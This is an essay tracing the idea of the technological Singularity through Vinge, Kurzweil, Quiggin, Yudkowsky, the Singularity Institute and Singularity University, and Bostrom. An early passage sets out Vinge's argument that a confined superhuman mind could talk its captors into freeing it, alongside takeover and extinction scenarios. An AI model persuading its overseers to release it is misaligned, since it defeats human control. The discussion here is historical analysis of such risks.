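Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible at all, no one could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. That is a good reason to expect bans to be difficult, but it doesn't show that the Singularity is inevitable. In the 1998 discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge admitted to great sympathy with this view but was wary of it, noting that the same combination had driven many of the most successful ideologies, true or false.

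He didn't think people could lock up a superhuman mind either. If you were confined to your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, a year for you would be about 32 seconds for them. Over a few of your years, Vinge argued, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. Building in strict rules, like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, would make the machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

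Vinge wrote that the era after the Singularity could be "pretty bad". Humanity might become physically extinct, and that might not be the most frightening outcome. The new world would still have uses for minds of about human ability, as components. Some might only process signals, while others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in our time. Vinge drew an analogy with how people treat animals. He also argued, against Good, that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

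In his later talks, Vinge attributed much of the danger to the speed of the transition. A "soft takeoff" takes years or decades, so people may have time to plan. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that a "hard takeoff" takes perhaps less than 100 hours and that he found it very difficult to be optimistic about that. The worst version he could think of was the end of an arms race between two states, with decades' worth of espionage squeezed into the last few hours.

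By 2007 Vinge was not convinced that the machines would exterminate people, because he thought they would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup that could work without massive connectivity. He answered "about four hours" when his host at the Long Now Foundation asked how long machines might be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain.

### Making people smarter

Intelligence amplification looked like a gentler path, and Vinge thought it was very likely an easier one, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Much of it was already under way, though no one called it that. He reckoned that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, networks that made a group cleverer than its members, and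 direct links to the brain, which would greatly help some stroke patients even at 100 bits a second. The internet was developing fastest, and he thought it might produce a Singularity first.

Vinge had hoped to find a clearly safer route this way but reported that he hadn't. One of his reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". This elite differs from the shrinking group of productive workers because its members would be superhuman. Vinge also noted that millions of years of deadly competition have shaped human minds, so a mind designed from scratch might be kinder.

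In September 2005 he answered that the benefits should be spread as widely as possible and public research encouraged, since nobody could ban secret military research. Besides the democratic reason, he gave a practical one, that humanity as a whole was already a greater source of wisdom than any one human, and that technology could draw on it bit by bit.

### Claims about the unknowable

If nobody can see past the Singularity, it is hard to justify predicting that it will bring riches, extinction or the end of the human era. Vinge said all three were possible, and in his abstract he stated without qualification that the human era would end.

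Hanson made a version of this complaint in 1998. He argued that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels, if only slowly and in a general way, and that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" for people who might otherwise think seriously about the future. Vinge replied that he had no decisive argument against this. He still leaned intuitively towards the strong claim, but he would defend a milder one, that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He also described a superhuman that people could partly imagine, with a conscious mind not much deeper than ours and extraordinarily good intuition underneath.

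The objection doesn't refute the milder claim. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play just as well, but can predict losing. Similarly, people might be unable to foresee what superhuman minds would do but still have reason to expect them to prevail in a conflict. However, the beginner knows that the grandmaster wants to win, whereas nobody knew in 1993 what a superhuman mind would want. Without that knowledge, the prospect of superhuman minds is not evidence for either general prosperity or general ruin.

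Even the end of the human era, which Vinge's abstract predicted, does not follow from his definition of the Singularity alone. Nielsen suggested that superhuman minds might not compete with people at all, much as people have never really displaced bacteria, and Vinge found that plausible. In his September 1998 message, Vinge wrote that the definition left the form of the world afterwards "not at all specified or restricted".

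Vinge continued to speculate, and usually labelled it as speculation. A slide in his April 2005 talk compares the exercise to a tadpole's thoughts on wetlands management. He also had a serious reason to speculate. In a soft takeoff, people would have choices to make, and thinking about superhumans beforehand would be "a matter of life and death".

Vinge never settled on the mild wording. In 2007 he said that events after the Singularity were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". In 2010 he said that people knew no more than before about the world after it, though perhaps more about the approach to it. He still called the Singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome, a phrase that leaves open how likely the catastrophes are.

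Vinge had also begun to doubt that the rise of humankind was the best comparison for the Singularity. It might be more like the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. In that case, many kinds of mind would arrive within decades, unless the first ones blocked the rest. Vinge left open what would happen to ordinary humans among them.

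## Ray Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024: the Singularity as accelerating technology

The best-known version of the Singularity comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose work includes a 1976 reading machine for blind people and early speech-recognition software. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil described the Singularity as a coming period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that human life is "irreversibly transformed".

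This definition concerns the pace of change and its effect on people. It doesn't mention minds more intelligent than ours, although the book expects them. Kurzweil knew that Vinge had put superhuman intelligence first, and quoted the 1993 paper at length. But he opened his own argument with Ulam's sentence, which he treated as von Neumann's words and read as a claim that human progress is exponential. Ulam had written only that progress was accelerating, which is also true of hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil also quoted Good's paragraph, but stopped just before the condition about keeping the machine under control.

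### Two dates

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. His test for human-level AI is the Turing test, in which judges question a person and a machine by text and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil (2005) quantified the Singularity in *A singularity q + a*, writing that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

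Early in that piece he describes machines that match human intelligence and then far surpass it. When the questioner asks whether that is the Singularity, Kurzweil answers, "No, that's just the precursor." His Singularity comes later, when machines redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced people can no longer follow. Kurzweil's timetable puts the precursor around 2030, and by Vinge's definition it would already be the Singularity.

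### The law of accelerating returns

Both dates depend on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. People use the tools of one generation to build the next. Engineers design new computers on the old ones.
2. Better tools speed up the work, so the rate of progress rises with what people have already built. That gives exponential growth.
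3. As a technology gets cheaper and more useful, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises.
4. Any single method eventually runs out. Its progress follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then level. People then switch to a new method, and overall growth continues.

Computing had gone through five such methods by 2001: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. He also applied his law of accelerating returns to biological evolution, which he thinks technology continues.

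The essay includes a small mathematical model in which V is the computing power that a dollar buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, so W grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate also rises exponentially but computing power is still finite on every date. The essay makes a small algebra error here and ends with t² in the exponent, which gives slower growth than a double exponential.

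Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade. His total comes out if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end:

| Decade | Rate at its end (2000 = 1) | Years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 2000s | 2 | 20 |
| 2010s | 4 | 40 |
| 2020s | 8 | 80 |
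| 2040s | 32 | 320 |
| 2090s | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| All ten decades | | 20,460 |

If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years instead. Either way, the century gets 1,024 times as much progress as the one before, because the rate doubles ten times in a hundred years. The weak part of the calculation is its unit, since there is no agreed way to measure a year of progress.

### Why 2045?

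The 2090s contribute half of the total in the table, but the last decade of any such table contributes about half, so their share is no sign that something special happens then. An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere. If a quantity doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 1,024 over any ten years.

Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve", where a trend that nobody had noticed turns explosive. But the position of the knee depends on where the chart ends. If a quantity doubles every year, its line stays below 1 per cent of its final height until less than seven years before the end of the chart. Extending the chart by twenty years moves the knee twenty years later. In 2005 Kurzweil thought that technology was just reaching the knee, and in 2024 he wrote that the sharply steepening part had begun in the early 2020s.

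Kurzweil illustrates the knee of the exponential curve with a lake where lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1 per cent of it when the owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they have covered all of it and killed the fish. The size of the lake determines when the growth ends. By his reckoning, computing power will not reach such a limit this century, so he had to choose a threshold himself.

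Kurzweil acknowledged that growth would stay finite and would look like a rupture only to people who hadn't enhanced their minds. The point where those people could no longer follow the changes would be a real threshold, but he did not show why it should come at a billionfold increase. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* makes a similar objection, and asks why the events he predicted for the early 2030s wouldn't already be a profound and disruptive transformation. With one doubling a year, a millionfold threshold would bring the date forward to 2035, and a trillionfold threshold would push it back to 2055. His 2001 essay gives another landmark, 2049, when $1,000 would buy the computing power of the whole human race.

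### People who become the machines

Vinge treated intelligence amplification as one of several routes to a superhuman mind, but Kurzweil thinks the whole process leads to amplified human minds. He expects nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, to enter the brain through its capillaries and link its neurons to computers. The machine part of each mind would at least double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same, so the machine part would soon do most of the thinking.

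Vinge predicted in his abstract that the human era would end, whereas Kurzweil wrote that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". The difference is partly in wording, since Kurzweil also expects machine intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by 2100. He calls it human because it descends from human civilisation.

The merger also makes the change more gradual. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge listed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoffs.

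Kurzweil also compared the Singularity to an event horizon, but he found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond. He argued that people can say meaningful things about life after the Singularity, just as physicists have drawn conclusions about the inside of black holes without visiting one. The comparison is weaker than he thinks, because physicists reason from a well-tested theory of gravity and nobody has a comparable theory of what superhuman minds would want.

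Kurzweil predicts that superhuman intelligences will seem to be "devoted servants" to people who stay biological, meeting every human need with a trivial part of their powers. Vinge had doubted that anyone could make such a servant safe. Kurzweil gave similar doubts to Molly, a character from 2004 who argues with him and with George, a machine from 2048. She suspects that she will end up as George's "revered pet". When they compare preserving biological humans to preserving the rain forest, she points out how little of the rain forest is left.

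Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, complained that the book covers the dangers of genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail but does not adequately address those of AI. Kurzweil wrote the next year that superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled, which gives little reason to expect the servants to be devoted.

### Long life and a factory on the table

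Many of the popular images of utopia and wealth come from Kurzweil. In 2005 he promised that people would live as long as they wanted, which he distinguished from living forever. He expected biotechnology to overcome most major diseases during the 2010s. Nanobots would then destroy germs, repair DNA and reverse ageing, and eventually people would keep backup copies of their minds.

Kurzweil predicted that material goods would become cheap because, in the 2020s, inexpensive table-top devices would print almost anything from cheap raw materials, molecule by molecule. The same nanotechnology would clean up pollution and capture enough sunlight to meet the world's energy needs. He called this "radical wealth creation" and used it to answer worries about overpopulation.

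Kurzweil predicted that virtual worlds would involve all the senses, and that people could have different bodies in them and "beam" their experiences to others. Some of his promises were about comfort. Nanobots could deliver nutrients directly, so people could keep the digestive tract just for the pleasure of eating. At a conference in 2003, he said that drugs allowing people to eat without gaining weight were five to ten years away.

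The book describes the Singularity as "neither utopian nor dystopian", and Kurzweil took the dangers seriously enough to testify to Congress about engineered viruses. He was less careful in *Reinventing humanity*, a 2006 article for the magazine *The Futurist*. It describes a world without illness, hunger, poverty or pollution, where people live as long as they choose, and concludes that the arrival of such a world "is, in essence, the Singularity", which makes utopia part of the definition. People who use the word for a coming age of health and plenty may be far from Vinge's meaning, but they can cite Kurzweil in support.

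In *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, the magazine's assistant editor, Tucker, introduced the article by inviting readers to imagine a device that copies any object, from a Bernini statue to the hubcap of a 1978 Dodge Dart, and software that lets them be at work, at home and in a bungalow in Bora Bora at the same time. One of the invited critics, the sociologist Richard Eckersley, said he sometimes asked audiences whether this sort of vision excited them, and almost nobody said yes.

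Kurzweil had a more personal reason to care about death. His father died of a heart attack in 1970, aged 57. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of *More Everything Forever*, Becker (2025) writes that Kurzweil keeps 50 boxes of his father's belongings and hopes that an AI will use them to re-create his father.

### What changed in 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates but changed the definition. He now uses "the Singularity" to mean the event in which people merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He treats the pace of change, which was part of his earlier definition, as a cause of that event.

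Kurzweil has kept the date 2045 but changed the number attached to it. In 2005, he predicted that one year's new machine intelligence would be a billion times all human intelligence. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold. By 2024, the figure had become "many millions-fold". These quantities aren't directly comparable, so it is odd that he predicts all three for the same year.

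Kurzweil also became more cautious about describing life after the Singularity. In his 2024 book, he admits that nobody can describe it with confidence. He told the NZ Herald that people can't anticipate what something thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain will do, a view close to Vinge's.

Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that the world was still on schedule, but by his own figures computing had improved more slowly than he predicted in 2005. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which is also the figure he gives. In 2005 he had said that such measures were doubling about every year, which over eighteen years would have made computing about 260,000 times cheaper. At the slower pace a billionfold gain takes 40 years instead of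 30. He had also said that the doubling time had shrunk from three years early in the twentieth century to one year by 2001 and would keep shrinking, but by his account it has since grown.

An 11,200-fold improvement is still enormous, and it helped make modern AI possible. As of late 2026, Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI looks very good. The leading AI systems now outperform nearly all people at mathematics and much of programming, and they do a growing share of the research on their successors. Kurzweil recalls a 2018 survey in which experts put human-level machine intelligence around 2060. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the consensus was in the 2040s or 2050s when he began drafting the book and reached 2029 by May 2022. At one point it fell to 2026, early enough that he joked he was "technically in the slow-timelines camp".

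Whether he is exactly right will depend on the test. He has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on a strict version of the Turing test, which a machine could fail by being too good at arithmetic. Becker also quotes him as saying that an AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do", which is much harder than passing that test. Today's systems are still much better at some tasks than others, with three years left before the predicted date.

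In 2005 Kurzweil thought that scientists would scan the brain, work out its methods by the mid-2020s and use them to build AI. The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall, another of the critics in *The Futurist*, replied that AI built by other means would come first, and he was right.

Kurzweil had the order wrong too. In 2006 he expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025, a few years before human-level AI. No table-top factory has appeared, and in his 2024 book he expects nanotechnology to still be maturing in the 2030s. He could answer that a sufficiently intelligent AI will solve the remaining design problems, as he suggested in 2006. But so far his forecasts about AI have been much more accurate than those about physical technology, which most of the utopia depends on.

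### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil's most ambitious chart covers major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is ten times the one before, and the points fall close to a straight line.

Becker thinks the line comes from how people look at history. The biological events on the chart mostly lead towards humans, as if we were the goal of evolution. The technological events don't include gunpowder, Newton's physics, the railway or the germ theory of disease. People know the recent past in more detail, so they list fewer events the further back they go.

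This is enough to produce the line. If a historian picks one event from 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and so on, each event is followed by a gap of 90 per cent of its age, and the points make a straight line whatever else happened in between. The gaps shrink to nothing at the present day, as in hyperbolic rather than exponential growth, so such a chart, drawn in any year, would put the Singularity in that year.

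Kurzweil had anticipated the charge that he chose events to suit his theory. He combined fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped their entries into 28 milestones and found it too. This is a fair answer to that charge, but it doesn't answer Becker's main point, because everyone who compiled a list was looking back from roughly the same moment. The computing data are much stronger, since they record what machines could do and what they cost, but without the milestones Kurzweil has little evidence that one law has operated since the first cells.

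The other common objection is that exponential growth always levels off. Becker interviewed Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer on Intel's board, who said that the cost per transistor has risen in the latest generations and that silicon transistors are approaching the size of atoms. Kurzweil replies that a new method takes over when an old one levels off, which is the fourth step of his law. He adds that physics allows far more computing than anyone now has. By one estimate in his 2005 book, a one-kilogram computer could in principle carry out 10⁵⁰ calculations a second.

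That distant limit shows that growth could continue, but it doesn't ensure that the next method will be ready in time. In his second step, Kurzweil says that each advance makes the next one easier, yet the chip research that Thorstad cites became much less productive. Kurzweil's third step allows for growing budgets, so the trend can survive this decline, but spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

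### Quiggin's knife-edge

In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) granted that computing would keep getting cheaper and asked what would follow. He thought technical progress outside computing and communications had become very slow. He noted that his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as his great-grandfather's copy would have taken by steamer. A reader objected that publishing contracts were to blame for the delay.

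Quiggin considered two possible results of a thousandfold fall in the price of computing over twenty years. In the first, computers go on doing much the same things at almost no cost, so their contribution to growth shrinks to nothing and the rest of the economy carries on as before. In the second, they take over more and more kinds of work, as they had in photography and music, and each new sector starts to improve as fast as computing. He cited communications, where the rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990.

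Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, or the percentage by which people buy more when the price falls by 1 per cent. If it stays constant, a thousandfold price cut has these effects:

| Elasticity | Computing bought | Total spending on computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | falls to 3% of its old level |
| 1 | 1,000 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32,000 times as much | 32 times as much |

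Only a value very close to 1 keeps the economy growing at its familiar rate of about 3 per cent a year, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. He guessed that the true value was a bit above 1. He said it might stay near there because many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computation.

Kurzweil answers this sort of objection by saying that everything of importance will become information technology. Nanotechnology would turn goods into data plus cheap raw materials, and the price of computing would set the price of nearly everything. His case for general wealth therefore depends on nanotechnology, the part of his forecast that is furthest behind schedule. He had been too optimistic about the economy before. In his 2001 essay he wrote that the growth of the 1990s "was not a bubble" and would continue at a double exponential rate, but by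 2005 he accepted that share prices had risen far beyond any reasonable expectation.

Quiggin wasn't convinced that the Singularity was near, but he thought that even a small chance of such rapid growth was worth planning for. On 29 November 2026 he reposted the review in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), with a new introduction that applied it to the companies now building huge data centres. If superintelligent agents emerge, he wrote, AI will grow fast enough to take over the economy. Otherwise it may transform coding and mathematics but leave many other fields largely unchanged, and investors will lose most of the money they have put into the data centres. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible", but added that no one could tell for sure.

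## Three meanings and the organisations that took or dropped the name

By 2007 the Singularity had a research institute, an annual conference and a bestselling book, but the people involved still meant different things by the term. Yudkowsky (2007), an American AI theorist who had co-founded the institute in 2000, sorted their arguments into three schools, each with a fairly modest core claim and a much bolder one.

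| School | Core claim | Bold claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps speeding up and the recent past is a poor guide. | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be different in kind. | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict what a superhuman one will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
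| Intelligence explosion | Technology that improves intelligence closes a loop, because smarter minds are better at making minds smarter. | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it reaches any physical limit. | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky thought the core claims supported each other. Faster technology would bring smarter minds sooner, and smarter minds would speed up technology and make the future stranger. The bold claims tend to contradict each other, so he found it very annoying when people mashed the schools into "Singularity paste".

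He compared runaway improvement in intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many more atoms each split atom causes to split. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more of similar size, one improvement produces ten in total, counting itself, before the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1 more, the fiftieth round alone contains over a hundred improvements, and the rounds keep growing.

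### A forecast for 2099

Yudkowsky's example of a contradiction is a person who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. For illustration, suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, and that machines smarter than people arrive at the start of 2030. Extending the trend to 2099 gives 34.5 more doublings, so a dollar would buy about 24 billion times as much computing power.

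But each doubling took two years because human engineers were doing the work. If the new machines do the same work ten times as fast, a doubling takes about ten weeks, and computers reach the level forecast for 2099 before the end of 2036. The forecast is then 62 years too late, even assuming the machines never get faster at design. If the bold claim of the intelligence explosion is right, they would get faster, and the error would be larger.

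The bold version of the event horizon rules out the forecast for a different reason. Nobody could predict whether the new minds would want more computers, so nobody could draw a curve beyond 2030. This version also rules out the bold intelligence explosion, since "intelligence will surge until it reaches physical limits" is a prediction about what superhuman minds will do.

Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 avoids all this because it forecasts only when the first superhuman mind will appear. Kurzweil, however, predicts human-level AI in 2029 and his Singularity in 2045, so he has to extend a curve for sixteen years after machines have matched human engineers. If his law of accelerating returns already allows for better designers, as he could answer, the curve should bend sharply upwards around 2029, and he would need to know by how much.

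Vinge doesn't fit his school neatly either. He had retreated to a milder claim by 1998, and his 1993 paper describes a runaway growth in intelligence as well as a horizon beyond which the future can't be predicted. Yudkowsky's schools are therefore more useful for classifying claims than people.

None of the three meanings is about wealth. Yudkowsky wrote that the future in the event horizon school would differ in a way that "goes beyond amazing shiny gadgets", and he thought a school needed an argument, with premises and a conclusion, rather than just a definition. He rejected a definition from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, who had called the Singularity the time when technology develops fastest. He asked why that moment would be interesting apart from its definition. Defining the Singularity as universal wealth has the same problem unless the definition comes with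 an argument for how the wealth will come about.

He also listed a fourth meaning as a joke, attributing it to people who have read a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity and concluded that it is a religion for nerds.

### The Institute and its Summits

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence used the word "Singularity" for smarter-than-human minds and the intelligence explosion. In a short introductory talk, Yudkowsky asked what an AI with advanced nanotechnology would do. It might feed the hungry and heal the sick, or it might instantly wipe out the human species, and he thought the answer probably depended on how people had built it. The Institute existed because utopia was only one possible result of the Singularity.

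The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) warns that a self-improving AI might displace humanity without malice, as a side effect of using up resources that people need to live, such as carbon, oxygen or physical space.

The Institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a conference it founded in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The talk lists in *Singularity Summit*, an archive kept by MIRI, as the Institute was later named, show that speakers used the term in several senses. In 2007 Yudkowsky presented his three schools, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the Singularity would be "a period, not an event", and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel spoke on reaching a positive Singularity in nine years "if we really, really try".

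The 2009 Summit, at the 92nd Street Y in New York, had a particularly mixed programme. Anna Salamon of the Institute spoke on shaping the intelligence explosion, David Chalmers on simulation and the Singularity, and Kurzweil on the predictability of exponential growth in information technology. Other talks covered breeding animals for long life, quantum computing and self-driving electric cars, and a panel discussed venture capital. Aubrey de Grey, who works on ageing, compared the Singularity with the "Methuselarity", his name for the point when medicine extends people's lives faster than they age.

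More than 800 people came, and a weekend ticket cost $498, according to *Machine Intelligence*, a *Forbes* report by Myers (2009). Myers described the Singularity as the point when technology progresses so rapidly that machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses human intelligence". This definition combines Kurzweil's ideas of acceleration and merger with Vinge's idea of superhuman minds.

The talk on cars was especially popular, partly because of its videos. An insurance agent in the audience asked what would happen to collision insurance if nobody had accidents any more. Thiel called the Singularity the most important economic, political and technological question, and two hedge-fund managers had flown in from London because they considered it vital to long-term investing. Michael Vassar, then the Institute's president, told Myers that people after the Singularity would be as powerless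 as jellyfish are today. At one event, then, the name covered safer roads, good investments and the end of human power.

Academic computer scientists mostly stayed away from the subject. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student at Berkeley who had not attended, told Myers that no colleague had ever mentioned the Singularity. But Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit, the year they co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory.

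### Singularity University

Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who promotes private space flight, told Pae (2009), in *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems*, that the idea for the school came from Kurzweil's 2005 book. The launch announcement, *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (SpaceRef, 2009), dates the founding to 20 September 2008. Besides Kurzweil and Diamandis, the founders included two leaders of the International Space University, which was the model for the new school, and Pete Worden, who ran NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, where the school rented space.

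Google gave Singularity University $1 million, and the nine-week summer course cost $25,000, according to Digital Trends' *From Google And NASA, Singularity U*. Later corporate founders included Genentech, Autodesk, Cisco, the Kauffman Foundation, Nokia and ePlanet, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). The school was not an accredited university. Diamandis wrote in HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009) that the first class had 40 students from 13 nations, and that the round-the-clock schedule had already earned the school the nickname "sleepless university".

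The students covered ten fields, including biotechnology, energy, space, law and finance, with AI and robotics combined as one field. In four hours, they might hear Vint Cerf on the origins of the internet, Ralph Merkle on nanotechnology and an astronaut on the risks of space exploration. Then they had to design something that could help a billion people within ten years. Diamandis said that humans had evolved to think "locally" and "linearly", and that the University would teach them to think "globally" and "exponentially".

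This curriculum teaches the core claim of the accelerating-change school. The name "Singularity" reasonably fits under Kurzweil's 2005 definition, which was about the pace of change. But a graduate could learn all of it and help a billion people with clean water or cheap medicine even if no smarter-than-human mind ever existed.

From the start the University also planned three-day and ten-day courses for executives, and these have become its main business. Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program* advertises five days near Google's headquarters for $15,900, with the next course in May 2027. The price per day is about eight times that of the original summer course, before adjusting for inflation. The sample programme has sessions on food, finance, energy, transport and jobs, and ends with help on "the Monday problem" of how to use the ideas back at the office. None of the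 sessions is about what happens once machines are more intelligent than people, though one, on transcending human biology, covers longer lives and merging minds with machines.

Singularity University still takes its sales pitch from Kurzweil. *Education for exponential times* begins its case with his figure of 20,000 years of technological change in a century, and adds that every strategy leaders hold today suits a slower world. The University says it has more than 15,000 alumni, so many managers probably take the word "Singularity" to mean this kind of rapid technological change.

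### Nick Szabo's criticism

The computer scientist Nick Szabo, known for his early work on digital money, had several friends in the movement but criticised it in a blog post while both the Institute and the University still used the name. He accepted that computers can help make better computers, as they had done at least since the first compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. But he called the Singularity itself incoherent, "basically a religious idea", and a nifty concept for marketing AI research to investors who like very high risks and rewards.

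One of his arguments was the common one that exponential growth has to level off. His reason was that computing needs particles, and people can reach only so many. Even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes that. This is correct, but it does little to weaken Good's or Vinge's arguments, since neither needed infinite growth. A reader replied, much as Kurzweil does, that the physical limits are very far off, so growth can level off far above human intelligence.

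Szabo also argued that if a singularity is something people can't see past, then the stock market is a rolling singularity, and so is most weather. The same reader pointed out that people know a lot about markets and weather in general, such as the long-run return on shares, even if they can't predict a particular day. But they can't say whether there will be any people after Vinge's Singularity.

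His best argument was about specialisation. Modern economies get their wealth from dividing up work, and computers had taken over human skills one at a time, beginning with arithmetic, then accounting and typesetting. Each of these programs did one thing very well and nothing else. Szabo concluded that even if someone built a machine with general intelligence, specialised machines would "soundly beat it in the marketplace". He added that machines learn well only in areas that people can simulate accurately, such as electric circuits, and that these are rare.

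The evidence supported him at the time. The best reply is what AI companies have built since. In *Import AI 477*, a speech to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting, Clark (2026) lists recent advances by AI in mathematics, biology and the running of laboratory equipment. Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, points out that they all rest on the same technology, and most of them on a single general model. Clark has an interest in selling such models, but customers are choosing them over separate programs for programming, research and office work. Systems that learn from human writing and can then run real experiments also don't need a perfect simulation of the world first.

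Specialised programs are still better at some tasks. A chess program on a laptop easily beats a general AI model, and biologists predict protein shapes with purpose-built systems. But a general model can use these programs as tools, much as a person does, so specialisation has not kept general models out of the market.

Szabo's criticism of the movement was more convincing. A conference that puts superhuman minds, ageing research and a venture-capital panel under one heading looks like marketing, and Yudkowsky had already complained about this mixing of ideas. The charge of incoherence fits the mixture of the three schools much better than it fits any one of them.

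### Selling the name

Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it had acquired the Summit, along with the Institute's brand and the web address singularity.org. The Institute would continue under another name. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, said the meaning of the word Singularity "has broadened" since 2000, when the Institute began to study self-improving AI.

Money and a change of plan also came into it. The Institute's newsletter that month said that it had spent twelve years mainly on building a movement and now had enough supporters to turn to research. Most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". (Friendly AI was the Institute's term for AI that reliably acts in people's interests.)

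The organisation announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on 30 January 2013. It explained that it had agreed to the change to avoid confusion with the University (MIRI, 2013). In its market research, researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and they advised something very general, like the names of university departments. MIRI answered the objection that its new name didn't explain what it did by calling this "a feature, not a bug".

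The Institute's mission was still to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", which is very close to Vinge's definition of the Singularity, with the added hope of a good outcome. So the word stayed with the organisation that taught executives about fast-moving technology, after the one that worked on the Singularity in Vinge's sense gave it up. The Institute sold the name as part of a deal, evidently having decided that it was worth more to someone else, so calling this a rejection would be too strong.

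Yudkowsky moved to the narrower term "intelligence explosion". In *New report*, the 2013 post announcing *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he hoped economists would study this specifically, as distinct from "technological acceleration".

### Bostrom's replacement words

The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected the word in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought worries about advanced AI to a wide public. He wrote that people had used "singularity" confusedly in many different senses, and that it had picked up "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these senses and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he wrote instead about an "intelligence explosion" and "machine superintelligence".

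The choice also changed what Bostrom had to prove. He described how economic growth had sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and said that some people might take this as a sign of another jump, but he put little weight on that argument. He wrote that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously did not depend on curve-fitting, so an objection to Kurzweil's charts would not refute it.

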